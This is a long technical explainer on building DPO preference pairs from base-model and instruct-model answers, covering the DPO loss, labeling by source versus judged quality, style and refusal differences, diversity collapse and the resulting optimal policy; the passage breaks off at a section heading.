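# Base-model and instruct-model answers as the two sides of DPO preference pairs

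## What are base-instruct preference pairs, and what does DPO do with them?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to human judgements and then optimise the language model against it.

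A base-instruct pair contains one answer from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and one from its instruct version, the same model after further training to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. Anyone with both sets of weights can generate many such pairs without paying annotators. A pair is called instruct-over-base if the instruct model's answer is marked as chosen, and base-over-instruct if the base model's answer is. Few experiments have used exactly this contrast, so much of the relevant evidence comes from similar ones, such as a large instruct model against a small one.

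### From base model to instruct model

Pretraining teaches a model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Given a question, the resulting base model continues the text as a document. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced "George W. Bush" and continued with text about Jeb Bush's governorship of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answered in two sentences giving Bush's name and dates in office.

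Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict good answers to prompts token by token. Preference training, by RLHF or DPO, then works on whole answers, pushing the model towards better ones and away from worse ones. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for domains such as mathematics where a program can check the result. In Lambert's account, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and preference training mostly adjusts style.

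Developers stop at different points in this sequence. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared untuned models with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was tuned with SFT alone, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which was tuned with SFT and RLHF. Both count as instruct models, but fewer stages of tuning separate the two sides of a Mistral base-instruct pair than those of a Llama 2 pair.

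Many papers on preference training use "base model" for whatever checkpoint (saved set of weights) they start from. The three "base models" in *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) are all instruct models: LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" for a model that has already been through SFT. Calling such a checkpoint the "starting model" is clearer, because it leaves "base model" for a pretrained model with no instruction tuning.

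### Getting a base model to answer

Pretraining doesn't teach a model to treat a question as something to answer. Lin and colleagues list the usual failures: the model repeats the question, makes up more questions, gives background, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully. Collecting base-model answers for preference pairs therefore requires a format that elicits them.

Developers train instruct models with a chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The model produces an end token when its reply is complete. Base models usually get plain text instead. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the prompt for base models consists of a one-line instruction, two solved examples (the author of *1984* and the capital of France), the new question, and the letter "A" for the model to complete. The instruct models received the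 same instruction and question inside their own templates, with no examples.

Worked examples in the prompt can greatly improve a base model's answers. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) retrieved about nine demonstrations for each prompt to an untuned Llama-2, which raised its win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 sevenfold over direct prompting. Lin and colleagues needed only three fixed examples, written in a polished assistant style, and a system prompt (a general instruction placed before everything else). But such examples also remove part of the contrast that a preference pair is supposed to capture, because a base model that has just processed three polished replies will tend to produce a fourth in the same style.

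When each model answers in its native format, some of the difference between their answers comes from the prompts. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) controls for this by testing both base and aligned models in plain text and in the chat template, which separates the effect of the format from the effect of the model. The same check would suit a preference dataset.

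A base model also needs a stopping rule, because in a question-and-answer layout it often finishes one answer and then writes another question. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, gave base models raw prompts in their evaluations and cut the output wherever a new line began with "Question:". When they gathered answers for training, they trimmed incomplete final sentences from the outputs of both models. Even so, several of the Qwen3-4B base outputs they inspected were empty or incoherent.

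### An invented pair

This example is invented, though both answers are of a plausible kind. The prompt is "Suggest a name for a small bakery by the sea." With no stopping rule, a base model might continue:

> The Salt Crust. My aunt ran a place called Gull & Grain until the rent went up, so maybe not that one. Question: Suggest a name for a dog groomer.

An instruct model might produce:

> **Sea Breeze Bakery** is a warm, welcoming name that suggests fresh bread and ocean air. Would you like a few more options?

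| What differs | Base answer (invented) | Instruct answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The name itself | Less expected | Conventional |
| Relevance | Includes a stray anecdote | Keeps to the request |
| Voice | Someone with an aunt | An assistant |
| Formatting | Plain text | Bold type |
| Ending | Runs on into a new question | Closes with an offer |

A DPO label applies to the whole answer and doesn't show which difference between the two answers mattered. If the instruct answer is chosen, training pushes against the base answer's runaway ending, but also against its more original name. If the base answer is chosen, training favours the original name, but also the imaginary aunt.

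### What each direction is for

A developer would build instruct-over-base pairs to make a model better at what post-training teaches, such as following instructions, keeping to the point, stopping when the answer is complete, and declining harmful requests. The base model supplies the bad examples. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, independently settled on a related design, with chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The reasoning, known as delta learning, is that the quality gap between the two answers (the delta) matters more than which models wrote them. Both Qwen models had been post-trained, however, so these pairs contrast large and small models and are only an analogy for base-instruct pairs.

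A developer might hope to use base-over-instruct pairs to recover the base model's variety while keeping the instruct model's good behavior. Post-training tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives to an open-ended prompt, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found by measuring diversity at each stage. Samuel and colleagues asked a post-trained Qwen3-4B ten times for a monster to populate an underground world and got ten near-identical translucent child spirits. They doubted that training on raw base answers could both restore variety and preserve good behavior, since such answers may ignore the instruction, lack the assistant's style or contain unsafe content. Their method, ReDiPO, has the instruct model rewrite each base answer, keeping its substance, before the answers are paired.

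### Source labels and judged labels

The simplest way to label a base-instruct pair is to mark the instruct model's answer as chosen and the base model's as rejected. This is a source label, a preference based only on which model wrote each answer, without judging the answers themselves. It assumes that the better model gives the better answer to every prompt. If the base model gets a fact right and the instruct model gets it wrong, the label still marks the wrong answer as chosen.

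Huang and Goyal sort preference datasets by where the answers come from and what assigns the label, which gives three common types:

- Same source with a reward-model label (SS-RM). One model writes several answers and a scoring model ranks them. The team behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) worked in this way, with a language model as judge: it drew four answers per prompt from its own SFT model, had gpt-oss-120b score them, and paired the highest with the lowest. It also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.
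- Different sources with a reward-model label (DS-RM). Two models, or two people, write one answer each, and a reward model or a judge picks the better.
- Different sources with a fixed label (DS-Fix). Two models write one answer each, and the answer from the supposedly stronger model always wins. This is the source label.

Their experiment shows how often labeling answers by source can give a different result from labeling them by judged quality. For each of 60,000 prompts, they took one answer from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. A reward model scored Gemma's answer higher in roughly 70% of cases. The DS-Fix version of the dataset kept the same answers but always chose Gemma's, so its labels differed from the reward model's on about 30% of prompts, and the average reward margin fell by half. The reward model can be wrong, however, and both sources were instruct models.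 A base model with no worked examples in its prompt would presumably lose to its instruct version more often than Mistral lost to Gemma, which would make the source label more accurate on overall quality.

Accuracy is only part of the trouble. Huang and Goyal's own metric, the distance-calibrated reward margin that gives *DCRM* its title, compares the useful difference within a pair with the total difference:

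DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the reward margin, e is the number of token edits that turn one answer into the other, p is the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities under the starting model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the starting model, p averaged 32 when both answers came from that model, 159 when both came from Mistral, and 226 when one came from Gemma and the other from Mistral. Answers from two different models differ in many ways that have little to do with quality, and DPO cannot filter out those differences.

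Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this in a formula. Take any yes-or-no feature of an answer, such as whether it contains bullet points. Suppose that it appears in a share p₁ of one model's answers and a share p₂ of the other's, and that the models write independently. Under a source label, a rule that looks at this feature alone picks out the chosen answer with accuracy

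½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

If 60% of instruct answers and 5% of base answers had bullet points (invented figures), a rule that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither has them, would choose the instruct answer 77.5% of the time without considering content. More data from the same two models would not change that figure.

Curci and colleagues checked this on instruct models of different sizes. With Qwen3-4B as the chosen source and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that drew on many models and used a judge. Pairs from the OLMo 2 family had almost no such length gap, but for one of them, a simple classifier given only formatting marks could distinguish chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems with a score of 83%, where 50% is chance. For another pair of models, picked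 as an extreme case, the score was 100%. The style gap between a base model and its instruct version is likely to be at least as wide.

A label can also come from a diversity score. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the most diverse answer above a quality threshold as the chosen answer and the least diverse answer below a quality threshold as the rejected one. In ReDiPO, Samuel and colleagues consider only pairs with similar reward scores and choose the answer with the higher marginal diversity, which is 1 minus its similarity to the closest other candidate for that prompt. The candidates include both rewritten base answers and ordinary instruct answers, so a base-derived answer can be either chosen or rejected. ReDiPO is evidence about using base-model material in DPO, but only indirect evidence about labeling pairs by source, with the base answer preferred over the instruct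 answer.

### The DPO loss

However the label came about, the calculation is the same. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x. Let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability under the reference model, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the starting model. DPO computes a scaled margin m and, from it, a loss:

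m = β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ]

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Each logarithm inside the brackets is a log-ratio, which measures how far training has moved the answer's probability from the reference model's. β (beta) is a positive number that scales the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward of an answer. With these rewards as the scores, σ(m) is the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning two scores into a probability of winning.

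At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and m = 0. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss for a pair is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 8, the chosen answer becomes about 7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about 1/3,000 as probable. The log-ratios now differ by 2 − (−8) = 10. With β = 0.1, this gives m = 0.1 × 10 = 1 and σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss drops to 0.313.

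The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it would also be 0.313 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 3 and the rejected one's by 13. Lambert notes that DPO tends to lower both in practice.

The gradient shows what a training step does:

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing the model's weights increases a quantity fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which pushes the probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down. The factor σ(−m) scales each pair's influence on the update. It falls from 0.5 to 0.269 over the worked example, so a pair that the model already separates well has less influence than one it still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

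A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. Samuel and colleagues used 0.10 for one model and 0.03 for two others. At 0.03, the changes in the worked example give a margin of only 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, which leaves much more pressure to keep moving. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), pairs with a small gap in implicit reward do better with a small β, while pairs with a large gap need a larger β to prevent overfitting. Pairs of raw base and instruct answers probably have a large gap, so they would need a higher β than ReDiPO's quality-matched pairs.

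Length also matters, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If each token's log-probability drops by 0.04, the log-probability of a 200-token answer drops by 8. Curci and colleagues used a variant of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer, which reduces this effect but does not remove differences in style.

Base-instruct pairs fit the original DPO recipe poorly in two ways. Rafailov and colleagues drew both answers from the reference model, so both were on-policy at the start of training, meaning that they came from the model being trained. In a base-instruct pair, at most one answer is on-policy at the start, and neither is if training starts from a third model. The loss also uses the same prompt x for both answers, but a developer may generate the base answer with worked examples in the prompt and then train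 with a chat template. The loss then uses the probability of the base answer given a prompt that was not used to generate it.

What the loss favours depends on all of these choices. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that in one special case, with β = 1 and rejected answers from the reference model, the ideal outcome of DPO is a model that reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers.

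## How do a base model's answers differ from an instruct model's?

Whichever answer a developer marks as chosen, a source label is a useful training signal only if three assumptions hold:

- Quality: the preferred model's answers are better on average in the respect that the developer cares about.
- Relevance: that respect accounts for much of the difference between the two answers.
- Overlap: the two models' answers are similar enough for a comparison between them to be informative.

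The quality assumption holds on most tasks when the instruct model is fully post-trained. The relevance assumption is the weakest of the three, because the base model's answer differs from the instruct model's in almost every way.

### Following instructions, format and stopping

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested Olmo 3 7B at each stage of its post-training. Their paper, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, has the widest set of matched scores.

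| Olmo 3 7B | Base | After SFT | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable constraints): prompts fully satisfied | 44.7% | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| WildBench (real user requests): judge's score, −8 to 10 | −2.0 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries): wins against reference summaries | 47.7% | 20.0% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics): solved at least once in 16 tries | 94.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
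| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions): right at least once in 16 tries | 28.5% | 24.0% | 19.6% |

The final Instruct model is far better than the base model at doing what the user asked. However, it is no better at finding a correct answer to a mathematics problem in 16 tries, and it is worse on questions that invite a common mistake. The SFT column matters for anyone building pairs because some instruct models stop at that stage, where the summaries were worse than the base model's.

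A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, also compared the instruct models' answers with the base model's. It preferred the final Instruct model on 97.3% of story prompts and 91.0% of prompts from PRISM, a set about contested values, but on only 66.3% of the general instructions in Alpaca. Labeling answers by which model wrote them would therefore contradict the judge on about a third of Alpaca prompts. The judge preferred the SFT-only model on 48.7% of Alpaca prompts, so for that model the labels would agree with the judge no more often than chance. If the judge favors polished prose, these figures understate how often the base answer was better.

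Even when the instruct model is clearly better at a skill, many pairs carry no information about that skill. Averaged over 16 samples, the base model solved 52% of GSM8K problems and the final Instruct model solved 80%. If the two succeeded independently, both answers would be right in 42% of pairs and both wrong in 10%, so correctness would not distinguish the answers in more than half of the pairs. Only the base answer would be right in another 10%, though the real share is probably lower because both models tend to fail on the same hard problems.

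Some of the measured gap in competence comes from formatting. IFEval's looser scoring rule, which allows stray markup and extra opening or closing lines, raises the base model's score by 14 points and the final Instruct model's by 6. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the base model passed 1.6% at the first try and the final Instruct model 81.2%. A variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on code, without SFT or DPO, reached 66.5%, but its score on MBPP, another set of Python problems, rose only from 23.9% to 25.4%. A large gain on only one of the two benchmarks suggests that the model learned how to lay out an answer, or where to end it, more than how to program.

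The base model's HumanEval figure is questionable because the same paper reports 18% of base samples as correct in its diversity analysis. The post-trained models may also have benefited from training data that overlaps with IFEval and HumanEval.

### Which words change

Lin and colleagues examined the effect of post-training token by token. They had an instruct model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer up to that point, and recorded how highly it ranked the instruct model's next token. With Llama 2 7B, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

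The two models mostly agreed on words that carried information, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs. They disagreed mostly on words such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember", which open a reply politely, organize it, refuse, or introduce a closing reminder. Disagreements were most common in the first few tokens. Vicuna 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed much the same pattern. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. They supported this with their own evaluation, in which base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the tuned versions when given the team's three-example prompt.

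Those models date from 2023, and developers have since added longer and heavier stages of post-training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rather than by instruction tuning. It uses competition mathematics and measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models assign identical probabilities to the next token. The divergence from the base model was near 0 at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL. So sparse change isn't limited to older chat models, though a result on reasoning training doesn't establish that current instruct models also change sparsely.

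Few changed tokens can still dominate a comparison of whole answers. Take an invented answer of 200 tokens, 12 of which the instruct model gives a probability of 0.9 and the base model 0.01. The other 188 get 0.8 and 0.7. The log-ratio between the two models is the sum over all tokens:

12 × log(0.9 / 0.01) + 188 × log(0.8 / 0.7) ≈ 54 + 25 = 79

The 12 tokens make up 6% of the answer but about two-thirds of the log-ratio. If they are mostly greetings, connectives and warnings, then most of the difference between the two models on this answer is style.

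Lin and colleagues' method also understates how far two freely written answers differ. At every step the base model continued text the instruct model had already written, so it never had to start the reply itself. In a real preference pair, each model writes its own opening, such as "Thank you for asking!" or "My aunt ran a place", and the texts diverge from there.

### Style as a giveaway

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how well style alone reveals a text's source, using the text itself rather than token probabilities. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and used a judge model to screen out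 degenerate base outputs, which removes two of the easiest clues.

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. One of the detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, did not show this pattern, but it also misclassified human text more often. In all five kinds of text, the post-trained models' continuations also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large corpus of human writing than the base models' did.

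These rates fit into the formula from Curci and colleagues for how well a single yes-or-no feature predicts a source label. With "Pangram flags it" as the feature, the accuracy is

½ + ½ |0.985 − 0.092| ≈ 0.95

A model could therefore learn to tell chosen from rejected by style alone in about 95% of such pairs, even with lengths roughly equal and broken base outputs removed. The figure could be higher or lower for chat answers, because continuing an essay is a different task from answering a question. But with a cue this reliable, it is hard to see how a difference in helpfulness could have much effect on what the model learns. This is the most serious problem for the relevance assumption.

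### Refusals

Base models also refuse harmful requests, though less often than chat models, which developers deliberately train to refuse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat counterpart is Vicuna 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted only answers that began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as refusals, so they probably missed some that the base models worded differently.

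They also asked whether the base and chat versions refuse through the same internal mechanism. Earlier work had found a direction in a chat model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that controls refusal. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised their refusals of harmful requests above 88%. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma nearly eliminated refusals, so chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there in those two families. In LLaMA 1, by contrast, removing the direction did not stop the refusals, which were short and blunt or amounted to claims of not understanding.

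Several readers of the study objected that Qwen and Gemma are not pure base models. Recent pretraining data often includes assistant-style text, and developers filter unsafe material out of it. LLaMA 1 partly addresses this objection because its web data predates ChatGPT. One of the researchers then tried Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a documented public dataset, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming to be incapable of helping. Base models do refuse harmful requests, but the rate depends heavily on the prompt and the pretraining data, so the 48% average can't be relied on for other models or prompts.

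If 48% of base answers and 90% of instruct answers to harmful prompts are refusals, then between 42% and 52% of preference pairs must combine an instruct refusal with a base answer that doesn't refuse. Labels that favor the instruct answer would reward refusal in all of those pairs, while labels that favor the base answer would penalize it, which is a good reason to keep harmful prompts out of a dataset meant to restore variety. Some base answers neither refuse nor give harmful help. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request, and Pythia often produced nonsense. In roughly half of the pairs, either both answers would refuse or neither would, and the label would reflect some other difference, such as whether a refusal is curt or comes with a lecture.

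### Resemblance to people

Post-training also makes a model worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model gave to each participant's actual response. Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison.

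The average gap for instruct models was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but it has grown. Across four generations of Qwen it went from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even as the base models improved. Post-trained models may miss the noise in human behavior because they are more certain, but this can't fully explain the gap. Their single most probable guess also matched people less often than before post-training, which greater certainty alone would not cause.

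Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, suggest that preference training itself is part of the cause. They call the difference between the answers people prefer and the answers people give the "Turing-test gap". If a model already answers the way people do, training it to favor some of those answers over others moves it away from the distribution of human answers, even when the preferences come from people.

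To test this, they ran DPO on two instruct models, using pairs of human-written answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange. In all four model-dataset combinations, DPO improved the fit to human preferences but lowered the probability of unseen human answers. When they first fine-tuned the models on human answers (SFT), DPO then moved the models' text further from human text in all four cases. Without SFT, DPO moved it closer in three of the four, because the models could still learn from the answers themselves. The study included no base models, so it supports a mechanism but doesn't measure the difference between base and instruct models.

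One of its other experiments comes closer to a base-over-instruct pair. Yuan and colleagues marked a human answer as chosen and the instruct model's own answer as rejected, based only on source. Before this training, the instruct models' answers were longer and less varied than people's. After DPO on these pairs, answers to the Reddit questions stayed close to the instruct model's usual style, and answers to the Stack Exchange questions became shorter than human ones. Ordinary SFT on human answers brought both length and variety much closer to human levels. Since the model did not learn to write like people even when the chosen answers were human-written, expectations should be lower for pairs whose chosen answers merely come from a more human-like model.

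Calibration is separate from human likeness. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. None of these studies measures this directly, but Karouzos and colleagues report results from majority voting, in which the most frequent of 16 answers wins. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, so agreement among its samples was a useful sign of correctness. Voting added only 0.4 points for Olmo 3 Think, a version trained to reason at length, because its 16 answers were nearly all the same. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy for every model, including the base model, because the samples converged on the misconception. These results are weak evidence that post-training makes agreement among samples a poorer guide to correctness in mathematics, and no evidence that a base model is less confident when it repeats a misconception. A preference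 pair cannot show calibration, because one answer from each model doesn't show how often either is right.

### Where the variety goes

The main subject of *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* is the stage at which answers become alike. Olmo 3 suits the question because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage, along three routes from the same base model:

- Think goes through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
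- Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT, goes through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in six variants with different rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 checkpoints, on 15 tasks ranging from code to stories. They scored the answers in four ways: how varied the wording is, adjusted for length; how far apart the answers are in meaning, measured by the distance between sentence embeddings; how often the answers contradict rather than imply one another; and the effective number of distinct answers among the 16, called the Vendi score. For the Think models, they scored only the final answer, not the reasoning.

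This table gives the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a share of the base model's diversity:

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Across all tasks, 16 base answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 answers from the final Think and Instruct models to about 1.8. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 to 2.6. On story prompts, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it told much the same story in different words. Sampling settings explain little of the lost variety. The researchers used a lower temperature (a setting that controls randomness) than the base model's developers recommend, but this reduced the base model's diversity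 of meaning by only 11%. The reasoning format also explains little of the loss, since suppressing the Think models' reasoning made their answers less accurate without restoring variety.

Some of the variety that instruct models lose is in wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers. It was 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. So when a base answer differs from the instruct answer, it is often wrong on coding tasks and more often a legitimate alternative on open instructions.

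DPO lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points and Think's by only 4, partly because Think had less diversity left to lose. But that can't be the full explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller share of Think's remaining diversity, roughly a tenth compared with more than a third for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues propose that when SFT has already narrowed a model, the chosen and rejected answers both lie close to what it would write anyway, so the gradients are small and DPO changes little. A model that still has a wide spread gives DPO more low-probability answers to push down.

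This is plausible but untested. Olmo 3's developers took the answers in their delta-learning pairs from two Qwen models, and neither answer is necessarily close to what Think would write. The account also describes the gradient as proportional to the reward gap between the answers, but the DPO loss gives a pair less weight as the model separates it better. It would be sounder to say that two similar answers pull the model's weights in nearly opposite directions, so their effects mostly cancel. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the model's state from that of its data, because the DPO datasets differed. Instruct's had about 260,000 pairs to Think's 200,000, and added multi-turn conversations and pairs labeled by GPT models. The experiment does show that DPO's effect on diversity is not fixed. On GSM8K, DPO increased Instruct's diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement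 learning then removed more than DPO had added.

### Do the answers overlap?

Given several tries, the base model usually comes close to the final Instruct model in how many problems it solves at least once. Their GSM8K scores over 16 tries are almost equal, and on MBPP the base model solved 54.0% of problems at least once, against 53.2% for the Instruct model. On such tasks, a developer who samples enough base answers will find good ones to pair with the instruct model's. On IFEval, the base model satisfied the constraints at least once for 74.1% of prompts, against 89.3%. On HumanEval, however, it solved only 14.0% of problems at least once, against 98.2%, so base answers there mostly serve as examples of failure.

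Base and instruct models' answers overlap very little in form. In the invented 200-token answer above, the base model gives 12 tokens a probability of 0.01 each, and those tokens alone multiply the probability of the whole answer by 10⁻²⁴. The base model could produce every fact in that answer but would almost never write the answer itself. Anand and colleagues' detector rates suggest that the text readers see also overlaps little, since Pangram classified fewer than one in ten base continuations as machine-written.

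When the base and instruct answers have equally good content, they differ in little besides form. If the base answer is off-topic or broken, the two do differ in quality, but a competent starting model has already learned that difference. The pairs that are informative for training are those where both answers are coherent attempts and one is better in the respect that matters, but knowing which model wrote each answer doesn't help identify these pairs.

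### What a single label mixes together

As in the bakery example, training on one label rewards every difference between two answers at once. Differences in competence, style, length and refusal are visible within a single pair, although which answer is longer can depend on the stopping rule. The instruct model's narrower range of ideas is visible only across many pairs, where its answers resemble one another more than the base model's do.

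In an invented example, the prompt is "Write the text a 16-year-old sends a friend when her bus is late for the cinema." The base model writes, "bus is being SO slow save me a seat pls. dont let tom sit there". The instruct model writes, "Hi Emma! My bus is running a little late, but I'm really looking forward to the film. Could you please save me a seat? See you soon! 🎬" Both messages make the request and stop without running on. The base answer is better because the prompt calls for a teenager's text, and the instruct answer reads like a polite adult's.

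The base model's answer is the better one in this pair, so labeling the instruct answer as preferred would be a mistake, and it would reward tidy punctuation, courtesy and extra length. Labeling the base answer as preferred is correct here, but it also rewards missing apostrophes and abrupt endings, and would reward them again on the next prompt, a request for a cover letter.

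## Which policy does the DPO objective favour when each side comes from one model?

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, a short calculation shows that DPO with unlimited data would reweight the reference model's policy (its probabilities over the possible answers to each prompt) towards answers that the chosen source writes more often than the rejected source does, regardless of their quality. When the reference is one of the two models in a base-instruct pair, DPO can only lead to the base model, the instruct model, a blend of them, or an exaggeration of one of them.

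### From guessing the source to the optimal policy

For a given prompt, let p⁺(y) be the probability that the chosen source produces the answer y, and p⁻(y) the probability that the rejected source does. Each pair contains one answer drawn independently from each source.

Suppose a pair contains the answers y₁ and y₂ but has lost its label. Either the chosen source wrote y₁ and the rejected source wrote y₂, which has probability p⁺(y₁)p⁻(y₂), or it was the other way round, which has probability p⁺(y₂)p⁻(y₁). The chance that y₁ is the chosen answer is therefore

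P(y₁ chosen) = p⁺(y₁)p⁻(y₂) / [ p⁺(y₁)p⁻(y₂) + p⁺(y₂)p⁻(y₁) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by p⁺(y₁)p⁻(y₂) gives

P(y₁ chosen) = σ( s(y₁) − s(y₂) ), where s(y) = log( p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with s as the score, so source-labeled pairs fit the preference model behind DPO exactly, even though nobody has expressed a preference. The score measures only how typical an answer is of one source rather than the other.

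DPO trains a classifier of the same form, with implicit rewards in place of s. Its average loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the implicit rewards of any two answers must differ by exactly as much as their scores do. This means that

β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = log( p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) ) + C

where π* is the optimal policy and C is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

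π*(y) = (1/Z) · π_ref(y) · ( p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) )^(1/β)

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches the same formula by differentiating the loss.

Statisticians have long estimated the ratio between two distributions by training a classifier to tell their samples apart. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, showed that DPO is a case of this technique, a connection that *BSO* (2026) also builds on. Kim and colleagues write the optimum for two answers at a time, which removes Z:

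π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · (odds that y₁ is the chosen one)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model writes y₁ ten times as often as y₂, and y₁ is the chosen answer in ten out of every eleven pairs that contain both, which is odds of 10 to 1. The optimal policy then writes y₁ 100 times as often as y₂ with β = 1, about 32 times as often with β = 2, and 100 billion times as often with β = 0.1. Developers commonly set β between 0.03 and 0.1, so the exponent 1/β is roughly between 10 and 33.

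The same policy also solves a reinforcement learning problem with s as the reward. It maximizes the average of s minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from that model's. The reward represents human approval in ordinary RLHF, but here it represents how much an answer resembles the chosen source rather than the rejected one.

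### What the calculation assumes

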